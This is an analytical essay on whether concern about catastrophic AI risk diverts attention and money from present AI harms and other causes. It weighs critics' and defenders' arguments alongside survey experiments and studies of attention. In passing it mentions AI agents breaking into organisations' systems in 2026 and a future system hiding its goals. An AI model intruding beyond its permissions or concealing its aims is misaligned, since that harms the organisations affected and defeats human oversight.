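# Does attention to AI risk divert resources from other problems, and how much spending would harm on the scale of weapons of mass destruction justify?

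## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe that future versions could kill many people, or everyone. Governments, foundations and companies now spend money and time on preventing that. In the public debate over this effort, critics make the distraction argument, that attention to catastrophic AI risk reduces the attention or resources given to other problems. Defenders make the proportionality argument, that spending on AI risk should match what societies spend on other threats of similar expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability).

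The two claims answer different questions, though people often present them as opposite answers to one. The distraction argument is about whether one problem gets less because another gets more, while the proportionality argument is about how much a society ought to spend. A hospital that opens a cancer ward by closing its clinic for mild skin complaints has diverted money, and most people would think it chose well. A hospital that spends a new bequest on a scanner nobody needs has wasted the money, even though no other ward lost anything. Similarly, concern about AI catastrophe could pull researchers and officials away from other work and still be justified, or it could leave every other budget untouched and achieve nothing. Showing whether diversion took place therefore does not settle whether the spending is worthwhile, but anyone judging that does need to count what the spending displaces.

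### How the dispute became public

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but other researchers objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and disregarded harm the industry was already causing (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024, *Views on AI aren't binary*). Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, then left Google to talk freely about the dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered in mid-May that people should focus on the "problems of today".

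Two weeks later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, which set the terms of the argument. In a single sentence, it declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton signed it, as did the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Executives of the major companies had not backed the March letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The new statement was much less demanding, because it did not call for a pause, propose a law or name a sum of money.

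The phrase "global priority" is loose enough that a reader can agree with it without knowing what budget it implies. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, came closer to a budget in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that future AI systems called for "the same level of effort". He was arguing for proportionality, but he gave no figure. The Center also called it crucial to address the harm AI already does, so the organisers were not asking anyone to take resources from that work. Critics worried that the statement would divert resources from it anyway.

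Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had already said that disaster scenarios had "distracted attention away from the near-term harms of AI", a remark the BBC repeated in *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*.

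Defenders answered that people need not choose between the problems. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, and Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise wanted a public conversation with room for both. This answer is more convincing for worry than for other resources. A regulator with ten inspectors, for example, cannot send the same inspector to two places at once. The strength of the objection depends on which resource is in question and whether its supply can grow.

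By late 2026 the dispute had grown louder, but its terms had changed little. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026) replied in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of existential risk was a convenient way to avoid known harms. After the November midterm elections, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported demands in Congress for a pause on advanced AI, and the reply that the real danger is the people who control it. The American public seems to share both fears. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, compared with 33 percent who worried more about AI agents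 acting on their own.

### The kinds of harm

Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and lost work. For example, a screening program trained on a firm's past hiring may give a woman's job application a low score, and no person ever reads it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* also lists the flood of low-quality generated content, the theft of intellectual property and the energy that data centres use.

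Many writers call harms such as bias and inequality "near-term" and catastrophic ones "long-term". Bristow and colleagues rightly object to both labels, since bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI systems could do serious damage within a decade. The two groups differ in that the present harms have already happened to people, while the catastrophic ones are so far only possible.

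Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills very many people. Existential risk is the narrower chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If a fire destroys half a village, the survivors can rebuild. The village is finished if the fire leaves no survivors, but also if a reservoir floods the valley for good after every villager has escaped. Definitions of existential risk go beyond extinction to include losses of this second kind. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* quotes one common definition in order to criticise the people who use it. That definition covers outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth and outcomes that would "permanently or drastically curtail its potential".

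The gap between the two is large, and much of the spending question concerns harms that fall between them. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* describes AI built into an autonomous nuclear strike system, where unexpected behaviour might kill millions. This wouldn't require a machine smarter than people, and a flawed, rather stupid system would be the more likely cause. Writers who reject talk of extinction often accept risks of this size. The Prospect article scorns the extinction story but accepts that AI might help malicious users make bioweapons, though this could be hard in practice. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title refers to estimates of the probability of AI doom, accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

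So a person can think extinction by AI is a fantasy and still support a large budget against harm on the scale of a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon of mass destruction (WMD). The 2023 statement blurred this distinction by comparing the risk of extinction from AI to dangers that include pandemics, even though COVID-19 killed millions of people without bringing humanity near its end. "Catastrophic" also has no fixed threshold, so a probability of catastrophe means little until its author states how many deaths count as one.

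### The ideas about resources

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same money, time or attention. Someone who spends an evening at the cinema gives up the price of the ticket and the dinner with a friend they would otherwise have had. It makes no sense to add the values of other alternatives, because nobody could have spent that evening at dinner, at a concert and asleep. People who complain about public spending often make a similar mistake by listing every good cause that the same sum could have paid for.

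Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that because resources are limited, policymakers and researchers should devote most of their time and energy to more urgent AI risks. This ranking depended partly on a forecast that systems capable of threatening people were still a long way off, and progress since July 2025 has weakened that forecast. Opportunity cost can change in this way even when nobody's values do, because the worth of each option depends on what people expect to happen.

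Crowding out happens when more attention or money for one problem causes another to get less. If a family cancels swimming lessons to pay for new piano lessons, the piano lessons have crowded out the swimming. If a grandmother had paid for the piano lessons, the swimming would have continued. Crowding out can also be partial. If a foundation spends an extra $10 million on preventing AI catastrophe and therefore cuts $4 million from its work on present harms, 40 percent of the new money has come from the old cause and the other $6 million from somewhere else.

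The hard part of the definition is "caused". The swimming lessons might have stopped anyway, perhaps because the pool closed in the same month. To establish crowding out, an investigator needs to estimate what would have happened without the rise, and a chart with one line going up and another going down does not provide that estimate. Opportunity cost does not imply crowding out either. The grandmother's money had other possible uses, so the piano lessons had an opportunity cost even though no other lesson stopped. Economists call a situation zero-sum when one side can gain only what another loses. Bristow and colleagues list how zero-sum resources are as one of the points of disagreement between people worried about present harms and people worried about uncontrollable AI.

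The last idea is the difference between an average effect and a marginal one. Suppose the occupants of a house with no smoke alarms face a 1.0 percent chance of a deadly fire each year. One alarm lowers the chance to 0.5 percent, a second to 0.4 percent and a third to 0.38 percent. Together, the three alarms lower the risk from 1.0 to 0.38 percent, or by 0.62 percentage points. The average effect is about 0.21 points per alarm, but the marginal effect of the third alarm is only 0.02 points, and a fourth will probably remove less. Using the average to estimate the fourth alarm's benefit would therefore probably overstate it at least tenfold.

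Deciding whether to add to a budget for AI risk requires an estimate of the marginal risk reduction, which is how much the next unit of spending would lower the probability of a harm. This can shrink as spending grows, as with smoke alarms, where the first one in a house helps more than the fifth. It can also grow, as with a bridge, which carries no traffic until the final span is built. Research on AI risk might follow either pattern, and the size of the danger is not evidence of which. A very large danger with a small budget is a good place to look for cheap reductions in risk, but it may also be a danger that money cannot yet do much about.

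### Two comparisons that the debate runs together

People who call AI risk a distraction do not always say what it distracts from. Some weigh catastrophic AI risk against present AI harms, and others weigh it against problems outside AI, such as disease, poverty, climate change and nuclear war. Lazar and colleagues did both in one article. They argued that the harms of existing AI systems should come before the risk of extinction, and they also pointed to the ongoing pandemic, to the war in Ukraine, and to climate change, which the 2023 statement had left out. Narayanan's remark to the BBC and the Brookings article concern priorities within AI, while the 2023 statement compared AI only with problems outside it.

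Work on AI risk competes with other AI issues for the time of technology journalists, computer scientists choosing a research topic, and legislators who can take up only one AI bill. It also competes with problems outside AI for money from governments, foundations and private donors, who could spend it on mosquito nets or vaccines instead.

The remedies also overlap to different degrees. Bristow and colleagues find that the supposed "ethics" camp, which works on AI's present harms, and the supposed "safety" or "alignment" camp, which works on loss of control, support many of the same policy proposals. They describe this division, which commentators tend to make, as a caricature. If a law required companies to test a system before release, the tests could reveal both bias against job applicants and an ability to design pathogens. New concern about catastrophe might then help reduce present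 harms instead of diverting resources from them. Such overlap is rarer outside AI, but better defences against an engineered pandemic would also work against a natural one.

Bristow and colleagues associate the alignment camp with utilitarian thinking, which aims at the greatest good for the greatest number, including future generations. They associate the ethics camp with views that give extra weight to people who are already badly off. If that is right, a count of expected deaths could not by itself settle the dispute between the two camps, because the ethics camp does not accept total deaths as the right measure. Comparing an AI catastrophe with a pandemic is easier in this respect, since both can kill on a large scale and the difficulty lies mostly in estimating the probabilities.

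The climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, all signed the 2023 statement. They had spent much of their careers on competing causes, and evidently did not see the ranking as threatening enough to make them refuse. This is only a small piece of evidence about whether attention to AI harms other causes, because signing committed no money. They might have answered differently if the Center had proposed moving money out of climate research.

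A finding about how AI catastrophe compares with other harms from AI does not apply to how it compares with problems outside AI. If someone showed that stories about extinction had pushed stories about biased hiring software out of the newspapers, a health ministry could not use that finding to set its malaria budget. A person can consistently believe that preventing AI catastrophe deserves more money than fixing biased software, and that fighting malaria deserves more than either.

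## The argument that AI risk distracts from other problems

People who call concern about AI catastrophe a distraction can mean any of four things. Some mean that the public and officials have limited attention, and that talk of extinction uses it up. Others mean that AI risk draws money and skilled people away from other work. A more hostile claim is that AI companies warn about distant dangers to avoid regulation of what they sell now. A fourth claim is that a narrow group has gained control over which AI problems governments discuss. Critics often make several of these claims in one article, but each can be true without the others. For example, a company could warn about distant dangers to avoid regulation but fail to divert anyone's attention.

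### Attention runs out

One version of the argument is about attention. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*).

Blake Richards, a computer scientist at McGill University, and three co-authors wrote in Noema that they expect calling AI extinction a global priority to draw attention away from other problems. Governments pass only so many laws each year, researchers can study only so many dangers, and funders pay for what they regard as priorities. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to gather around a few subjects. The other problems they name are AI's effects on workers, privacy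 and cybersecurity, along with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They compare AI extinction to an asteroid strike, on which societies spend relatively little because it is so unlikely. They object to ranking AI extinction with nuclear war and pandemics, but they don't want research on existential risk to stop.

Some of the harm critics foresee could occur even if governments had unlimited time and attention, because a rule that reduces one danger can make another harder to address. For example, if a government restricts the open release of AI models to stop a dangerous system from spreading, outsiders may find it harder to inspect models for bias, and small firms may find it harder to compete with large ones.

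The weak point in the Noema account is its claim that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Finite attention cannot explain this asymmetry, because time spent on either problem is time not spent on the other. The claim needs a separate premise, that work on present harms also makes catastrophe less likely, while work on catastrophe does little for present harms. The authors give some support for the first half. For example, defences against today's AI-assisted scams might also help against a more capable system that manipulates people. But they weaken the second half by accepting that some research on existential risk would bring immediate benefits.

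### Money and talent go elsewhere

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is concerned more with resources than with media coverage. In a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he said he wanted people to spend "more time and more money" on pressing problems that affect the world today. His complaint is about opportunity cost, so it can be right even if nobody has cut a budget.

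*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) makes a similar complaint about work within AI. It is a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people. The paper says "outsized resources" go to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. It cites OpenAI's grants for research on controlling superhuman systems, $336 million for AI safety from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and a British-led research fund backed by several governments and companies.

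These sums show that the field has money, but not whether that money came from work on present harms. A donor with effective altruist views who stopped funding AI safety might well turn to malaria rather than audits of hiring software. Loi and colleagues also looked at job advertisements in August 2025 and found that OpenAI and Anthropic had fewer research openings on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers. This comparison covers only two companies at one time, and it can't show whether they would have hired more people to study effects on society if they had worried less about catastrophe.

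They accept that research on present harms and research on future harms could in theory help each other, but they think the two compete because longtermists multiply even a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people. No present harm can match the result, and a violation of someone's rights barely counts in the calculation. On this account, longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method.

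This argument works against a strict longtermist, but many people who fear AI catastrophe don't base their case on future generations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and in *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they tell readers that it will probably kill them. Someone who believes that could reject longtermism and still put AI first. Their disagreement with AlgorithmWatch would then be about how likely the catastrophe is, and hardly at all about how to weigh harms.

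### Companies change the subject

In 2023 Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, called warnings of extinction a diversion tactic by the same people who had invested heavily in AI companies. She questioned the credibility of anyone who moved so quickly from praising the technology to warning about it. In the same month a *Nature* editorial, which Swoboda and colleagues summarise, argued that the doomsday story helps technology companies by encouraging nations to race for AI, bringing in investment and weakening the case for regulation. Thorstad added in a 2024 blog post that companies use the subject to look responsible, and that political leaders use it to distract from their own failure to deal with the harms AI already does.

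Loi and colleagues explain why a company might prefer to focus on the distant danger. They write that longtermist ethics "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models or investor returns". The companies' profits are safe if people keep control of AI, and no longer matter if people lose control and everyone dies. In either case, a company doesn't have to pay today for a biased product or a manipulative chatbot.

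In a third case, a government takes the warning seriously and stops companies from training or selling their best models. That would cost them a great deal, so warning of extinction is a risky way to avoid regulation. Industry executives have also made the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and that he doubted the speculative predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential risk at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. They may have been sincere, and so may the executives who warn of extinction, but if commercial interest is a reason to distrust either group, it is a reason to distrust both.

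### A narrow group sets the agenda

In 2023, Lazar and colleagues objected mainly to who would gain if governments listened to the industry's leaders. They wrote that the leaders had "proposed interventions that would further cement their power", and that the public should be wary of people who profit from introducing a dangerous technology and also want the job of protecting the public from it. They wanted a larger role for groups that had warned about AI's harm to society for years without receiving much attention. The *Nature* editorial likewise complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion and shut out other views.

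Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes a debate among factions, some concerned with business revenue and others with national security. Each faction presents its view as the only possible one, and lawmakers who miss the motives behind it may misjudge what a proposal would do. This version of the argument can hold even if no one lies, as long as the audience overlooks the interests of the people who choose the question.

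Loi and colleagues give a specific case. In 2022 a fellowship programme funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, later chose Heinrich as one of four senators to lead the Senate's work on AI. Loi and colleagues say this "demonstrates direct institutional influence channels". It does demonstrate access, but to demonstrate influence they would need to name something that Heinrich did, or dropped, because of the fellow, and they don't. Still, a funder that pays for staff in a legislature presumably hopes for some effect, and European readers, for whom the authors explain the case, might reasonably find the arrangement strange.

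### The argument in premises

Critics have mostly made these claims in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts, which leave out many of the steps in the argument that talking about extinction leads to neglect of other problems. Swoboda and colleagues, seven researchers who are mostly philosophers, tried to supply the missing steps. They don't claim that any particular critic would accept all of their reconstruction.

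The first premise is that talk of existential risk raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame the discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim their bills at AI that doesn't yet exist. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. Together the premises imply that the talk does distract people, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true.

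For each effect, the authors ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did the talk cause it? | Does it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | They find no evidence of this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry | Nobody has established this. The money could support work on both kinds of harm |
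| Executives dominate policy discussion | Partly. They are prominent, but academics and civil society groups also take part | Probably not. Their power and wealth came first | It could, but industries commonly resist regulation |
| Companies frame discussion around future risks | The evidence is limited. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands | Probably not. Companies have other strategies | It could, if they also played down current harms |
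| Politicians aim bills at future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle it could |

Swoboda and colleagues then reject the second premise more generally. They say that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, and that concern about extinction may also lead people to notice other dangers. Their evidence is data that Erich Grunewald collected in 2023 on public interest and funding. They call the distraction argument's claims "largely unsupported".

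### How well the verdict holds up

Their answer on hype and investment is convincing. ChatGPT attracted investors and alarmed other people, so investment and worry would have risen together even if neither had affected the other. Warnings may still have added to investment, since a product sounds more powerful when its maker calls it dangerous, but critics would have to show how much.

The answer on companies is much weaker. It cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from Google's Gemini "unacceptable". But Google was already embarrassed, and what an executive says during a scandal is a poor guide to what the company tells legislators at other times. The answer also cites whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators, but a company could do that and also talk about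 distant risks in public.

Their question about causes also leaves part of the accusation unanswered. They argue that executives were powerful before anyone discussed extinction, so the discussion cannot explain the executives' prominence. Gebru could accept this and still charge that powerful people use the subject, wherever their power came from.

The evidence on politicians comes from California and the federal government in 2023 and 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. This is good evidence against the claim that politicians ignored present harms altogether, but little evidence about whether they would have done more without the talk of catastrophe. Legislators spent time passing the bill that Newsom vetoed, and nobody knows what they would otherwise have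 done with that time. The authors concede that the British summit emphasised existential risk, but reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, as climate summits put warming ahead of air pollution. That explains why the summit's organisers chose the subject, but it doesn't show that other subjects lost nothing as a result.

The paper also covers only a few American cases, so it cannot show what happened in other countries or in later years. It came out before 2026, when AI agents broke into real organisations' systems and gave officials new reasons to attend to the larger dangers. The balance of government attention may have changed since 2024.

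Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter and would look worse if the distraction argument were right. That interest is a reason to check the paper's examples carefully, though it doesn't make any of them false. AlgorithmWatch also has an interest, since it works on present harms and would presumably gain if funders moved money towards them.

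The paper also accepts that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction. It disputes only that the distraction is significant, and it doesn't measure how large it is. In its example, someone worried about present harms might work on removing bias and abuse from the data used to train a model, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve nothing. A laboratory with one team would have to choose between these priorities.

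I think the largest gap, compared with the critics' own texts, is in the choice of effects. All four effects concern hype, executives, companies or politicians. The simpler claim, that people's attention runs out, appears only when the authors reply that attention isn't always zero-sum.

 

### Whether worries compete

The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the Washington Post that people should attend to the damage AI was already doing and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Scott Alexander replied in 2021 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, that present harm is no evidence against future harm. Nobody would argue, he said, that because climate change already worsens wildfires, it cannot cause famine by 2100. He also thought that work on present harms and work on future ones supported each other. Research into how AI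 systems reach decisions could explain why an algorithm denied a prisoner parole, and could later reveal whether a more capable system was hiding its goals.

Acemoglu, who has since won a Nobel prize, still thinks people discuss the wrong things. He told Fortune (2026) that they should be talking about corporate power and how AI displaces workers and increases inequality, although he was objecting to talk of capitalism, not extinction.

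In a follow-up post, Alexander asked when one worry really replaces another. He made up comparisons, such as telling people to worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war, and said he had never heard anyone argue like this. Several readers of Astral Codex Ten recalled hearing such an argument in early 2020, when commentators told the public to worry about flu instead of the new coronavirus. One reader gave what seems the best answer, which is that it depends on where the worrying takes place. Time Congress spends debating one bill is lost to every other bill, while philosophy students talking late at night can worry about as many things as they like. Another reader suggested that a subject crowds out others only once it takes up a large share of attention. Long-term AI risk took up very little in 2021 and takes up far more now, so Alexander's reply has probably weakened with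 time.

Some defenders of attention to AI risk think that worry about one AI problem increases worry about others. Someone who learns that AI might help to make a weapon will probably become warier of AI in general, and may then listen more readily to a warning about biased software. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes fear of AI doom as mostly an extension of what other critics already worry about, and wants the two coalitions to persuade everyone else together instead of fighting each other. The BBC repeated Narayanan's remark about distraction in 2023, but he has since said that he was wrong about it.

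One worry can also discredit another without competing with it for attention. One of Alexander's readers suggested that superintelligence sounds silly to many people and gives everyone who works on AI risk a bad name. If so, talk of extinction might increase the total attention to AI but still make legislators less willing to listen to complaints about hiring software.

Alexander's own attitude slightly weakens his case that the two causes are allies, because he spoke dismissively of one of them. In the same post he admitted that he tends to "put down a lot of the narrow AI risk research", and stressed that this was his own view and not that of people who work on long-term risk. His reason was that he found the evidence of AI unemployment thin, not that attention to one cause left too little for the other.

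### Fixed budgets still force a ranking

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the distraction argument by saying that the world can face several real threats at once, including nuclear war, bioterrorism and superintelligent AI. They add that they are not asking anyone to ignore other issues. This correctly answers anyone who thinks AI risk must be imaginary because other risks are real. But there may not be enough money to respond to all three threats. If a foundation has $10 million and receives three good proposals for $5 million each, it has to refuse one, even if all three problems are real.

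Yudkowsky and Soares call the danger from AI uniquely pressing because companies spend enormous sums on making AI more capable, while investors do not put tens of billions of dollars into creating superviruses. So they agree with Richards and his co-authors that some problems should come first, but disagree about which.

The need to rank problems does not favour either side. Richards and his co-authors rank extinction low because they think it very unlikely, and Lazar and colleagues put present harms first because they thought in 2023 that runaway AI was still some way off. Both rankings depend on forecasts, so a critic who changed her forecast could still believe that attention is finite but conclude that bias in hiring software distracts from the risk of extinction. Calling a problem a distraction implies that it matters less than what it displaces, and the scarcity of attention does not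 show that.

A funder also can't decide where to put the next dollar just by ranking problems by importance, because the decision depends on how much one more person working on a problem would achieve, as one of Alexander's readers pointed out. A foundation could therefore believe that extinction is the worst danger and still give its next grant to work on fraud, if the best researchers on extinction already had all the money they could use. Public alarm can also make some budgets grow. A foundation's budget for this year may be fixed while a government's budget for the next decade is not.

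### What each version predicts

If attention is limited, more coverage of catastrophe should leave people less concerned about present harms than they would otherwise have been. This effect should be easiest to find where space is scarce, such as on front pages and in the schedules of legislative committees. Researchers have also tested the idea on individuals in survey experiments, by showing some people headlines about extinction and then asking how much they worry about bias or lost jobs. The asymmetry in the Noema article also implies that headlines about bias should not similarly reduce concern about extinction.

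The claim about money and talent is harder to test, because it depends on where the resources would have gone otherwise. If the claim is true, a funder that starts to pay for work on catastrophe should give less to present harms than a similar funder that does not, and researchers who move to catastrophic risk should leave gaps that nobody fills. If most of the new money comes from donors who would never have paid for work on biased software, the claim is false for other work on AI, though it might still be true for malaria or animal welfare.

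If executives warn about the distant future to deflect regulation, they should do so most loudly when legislators are considering rules for current products, and their lobbyists should accept rules on future systems but resist rules on present ones. This pattern would be evidence of that motive. To establish distraction, an investigator would also have to find legislators who weakened or postponed a rule because of the warnings. If companies resist both kinds of rule, the simpler explanation is that they dislike regulation.

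If a narrow group controls the agenda, changing who is in that group should change which policies are proposed. For example, Senate offices with fellows whose funders care about catastrophe should propose fewer bills on present harms than comparable offices without such fellows. Public interest in biased software could rise even if the claim is true, because the claim is about who decides which remedies legislators consider, and wider public concern might not change who those people are.

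## Evidence on public attention

The claim that public attention is limited is the easiest version of the distraction argument to test. In experiments so far, people who read about extinction from AI did not reliably become less worried about the harm AI does now. But these experiments measured worry, and evidence from other crises suggests that attention is much more limited than worry.

### What happens when people read about extinction

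The most direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain). They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out whichever result looks best afterwards.

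One group of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

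The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The figure in brackets is the P value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so they adjusted these values upwards to allow for chance results.

| Rating and scale | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
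|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

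The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. The clearest change in that concern was an increase, in February. Even after reading about extinction, people thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

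The best evidence for the critics comes from the May experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, a fall of 0.42 points. The result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after adjustment, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The unadjusted P value in June implies a range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

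Participants in June rated the impact of existential harms about as high as that of immediate ones, which casts some doubt on the impact scale. Taken literally, the ratings would mean that human extinction matters about as much as biased decisions or lost jobs, which few people can believe. A ten-point scale probably has too little room at the top to show the difference. If so, it is also a poor way to find out whether thinking about extinction makes other harms seem small.

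Five headlines read in one sitting are also a weak substitute for years of news. Participants could give every harm a ten, whereas editors have to choose which stories go on the front page. The researchers also collected some rankings, asked about other problems in society and invited people to sign a petition, but the main text of their article covers only the three ratings. Their participants were members of the public, whereas critics worry at least as much about legislators, editors and funders. Hoes was suitably modest in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise treats the finding as evidence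 against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

### Worry and attention behave differently

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about the environment shrinks when other worries grow. Studies of the 2008 recession gave the idea some support, since doubts about climate change increased as the economy got worse. Covid-19 was a much harder test, because almost everyone gained a large new worry within a few weeks.

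Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, asked 1,858 British residents the same questions in April 2019 and again in June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", their rating fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55 percent still called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, against 33 percent for Covid-19. But the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020.

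Americans also shared far less news about the climate. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined every link that people in the United States shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Climate change accounted for 0.25 percent of links on a typical day before late March 2020 and 0.05 percent afterwards, a drop of 80 percent. The number of climate links fell too, so the drop was not just due to pandemic news increasing the total. Sharing of climate links recovered for a while that autumn, during record wildfires.

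Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about Covid-19 and paid it more attention, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The researchers, including Weber, the psychologist who had proposed the hypothesis, concluded that attention may be finite but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

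Worry about one problem may even increase worry about another. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analyses a 2023 telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians. Fifty-six percent of those who said the war had changed their lives completely were highly worried about extreme weather, compared with 44 percent of those it had affected least. The survey took place once, with no figures from before the war, so it can't show that the war caused the difference. Anxious people may be more likely to report both large effects from the war and worry about the weather. The paper also describes contrary evidence, including an experiment in which Europeans supported climate policies less after researchers mentioned Covid-19 or Russian aggression. People may therefore stay worried about a problem but become less willing to act on it.

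Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and concern about climate change persisted through the pandemic. Their result is therefore what the climate research would lead one to expect, and it doesn't refute a critic who says that people now talk less about biased software. But Covid-19 closed schools and killed people's relatives. Only a very big story displaces others on that scale, and warnings that AI could cause human extinction have so far been a much smaller one.

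### How many problems fit on an agenda

Researchers who study news and politics have long argued that institutions have a "carrying capacity", a limit on how many problems they can deal with at once. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) presents a mathematical model in which public issues compete for a fixed amount of attention, and tests it on three issues of the time. Some took attention from each other, but Zhu also found one-way attraction, where attention to one issue increased attention to another but not vice versa.

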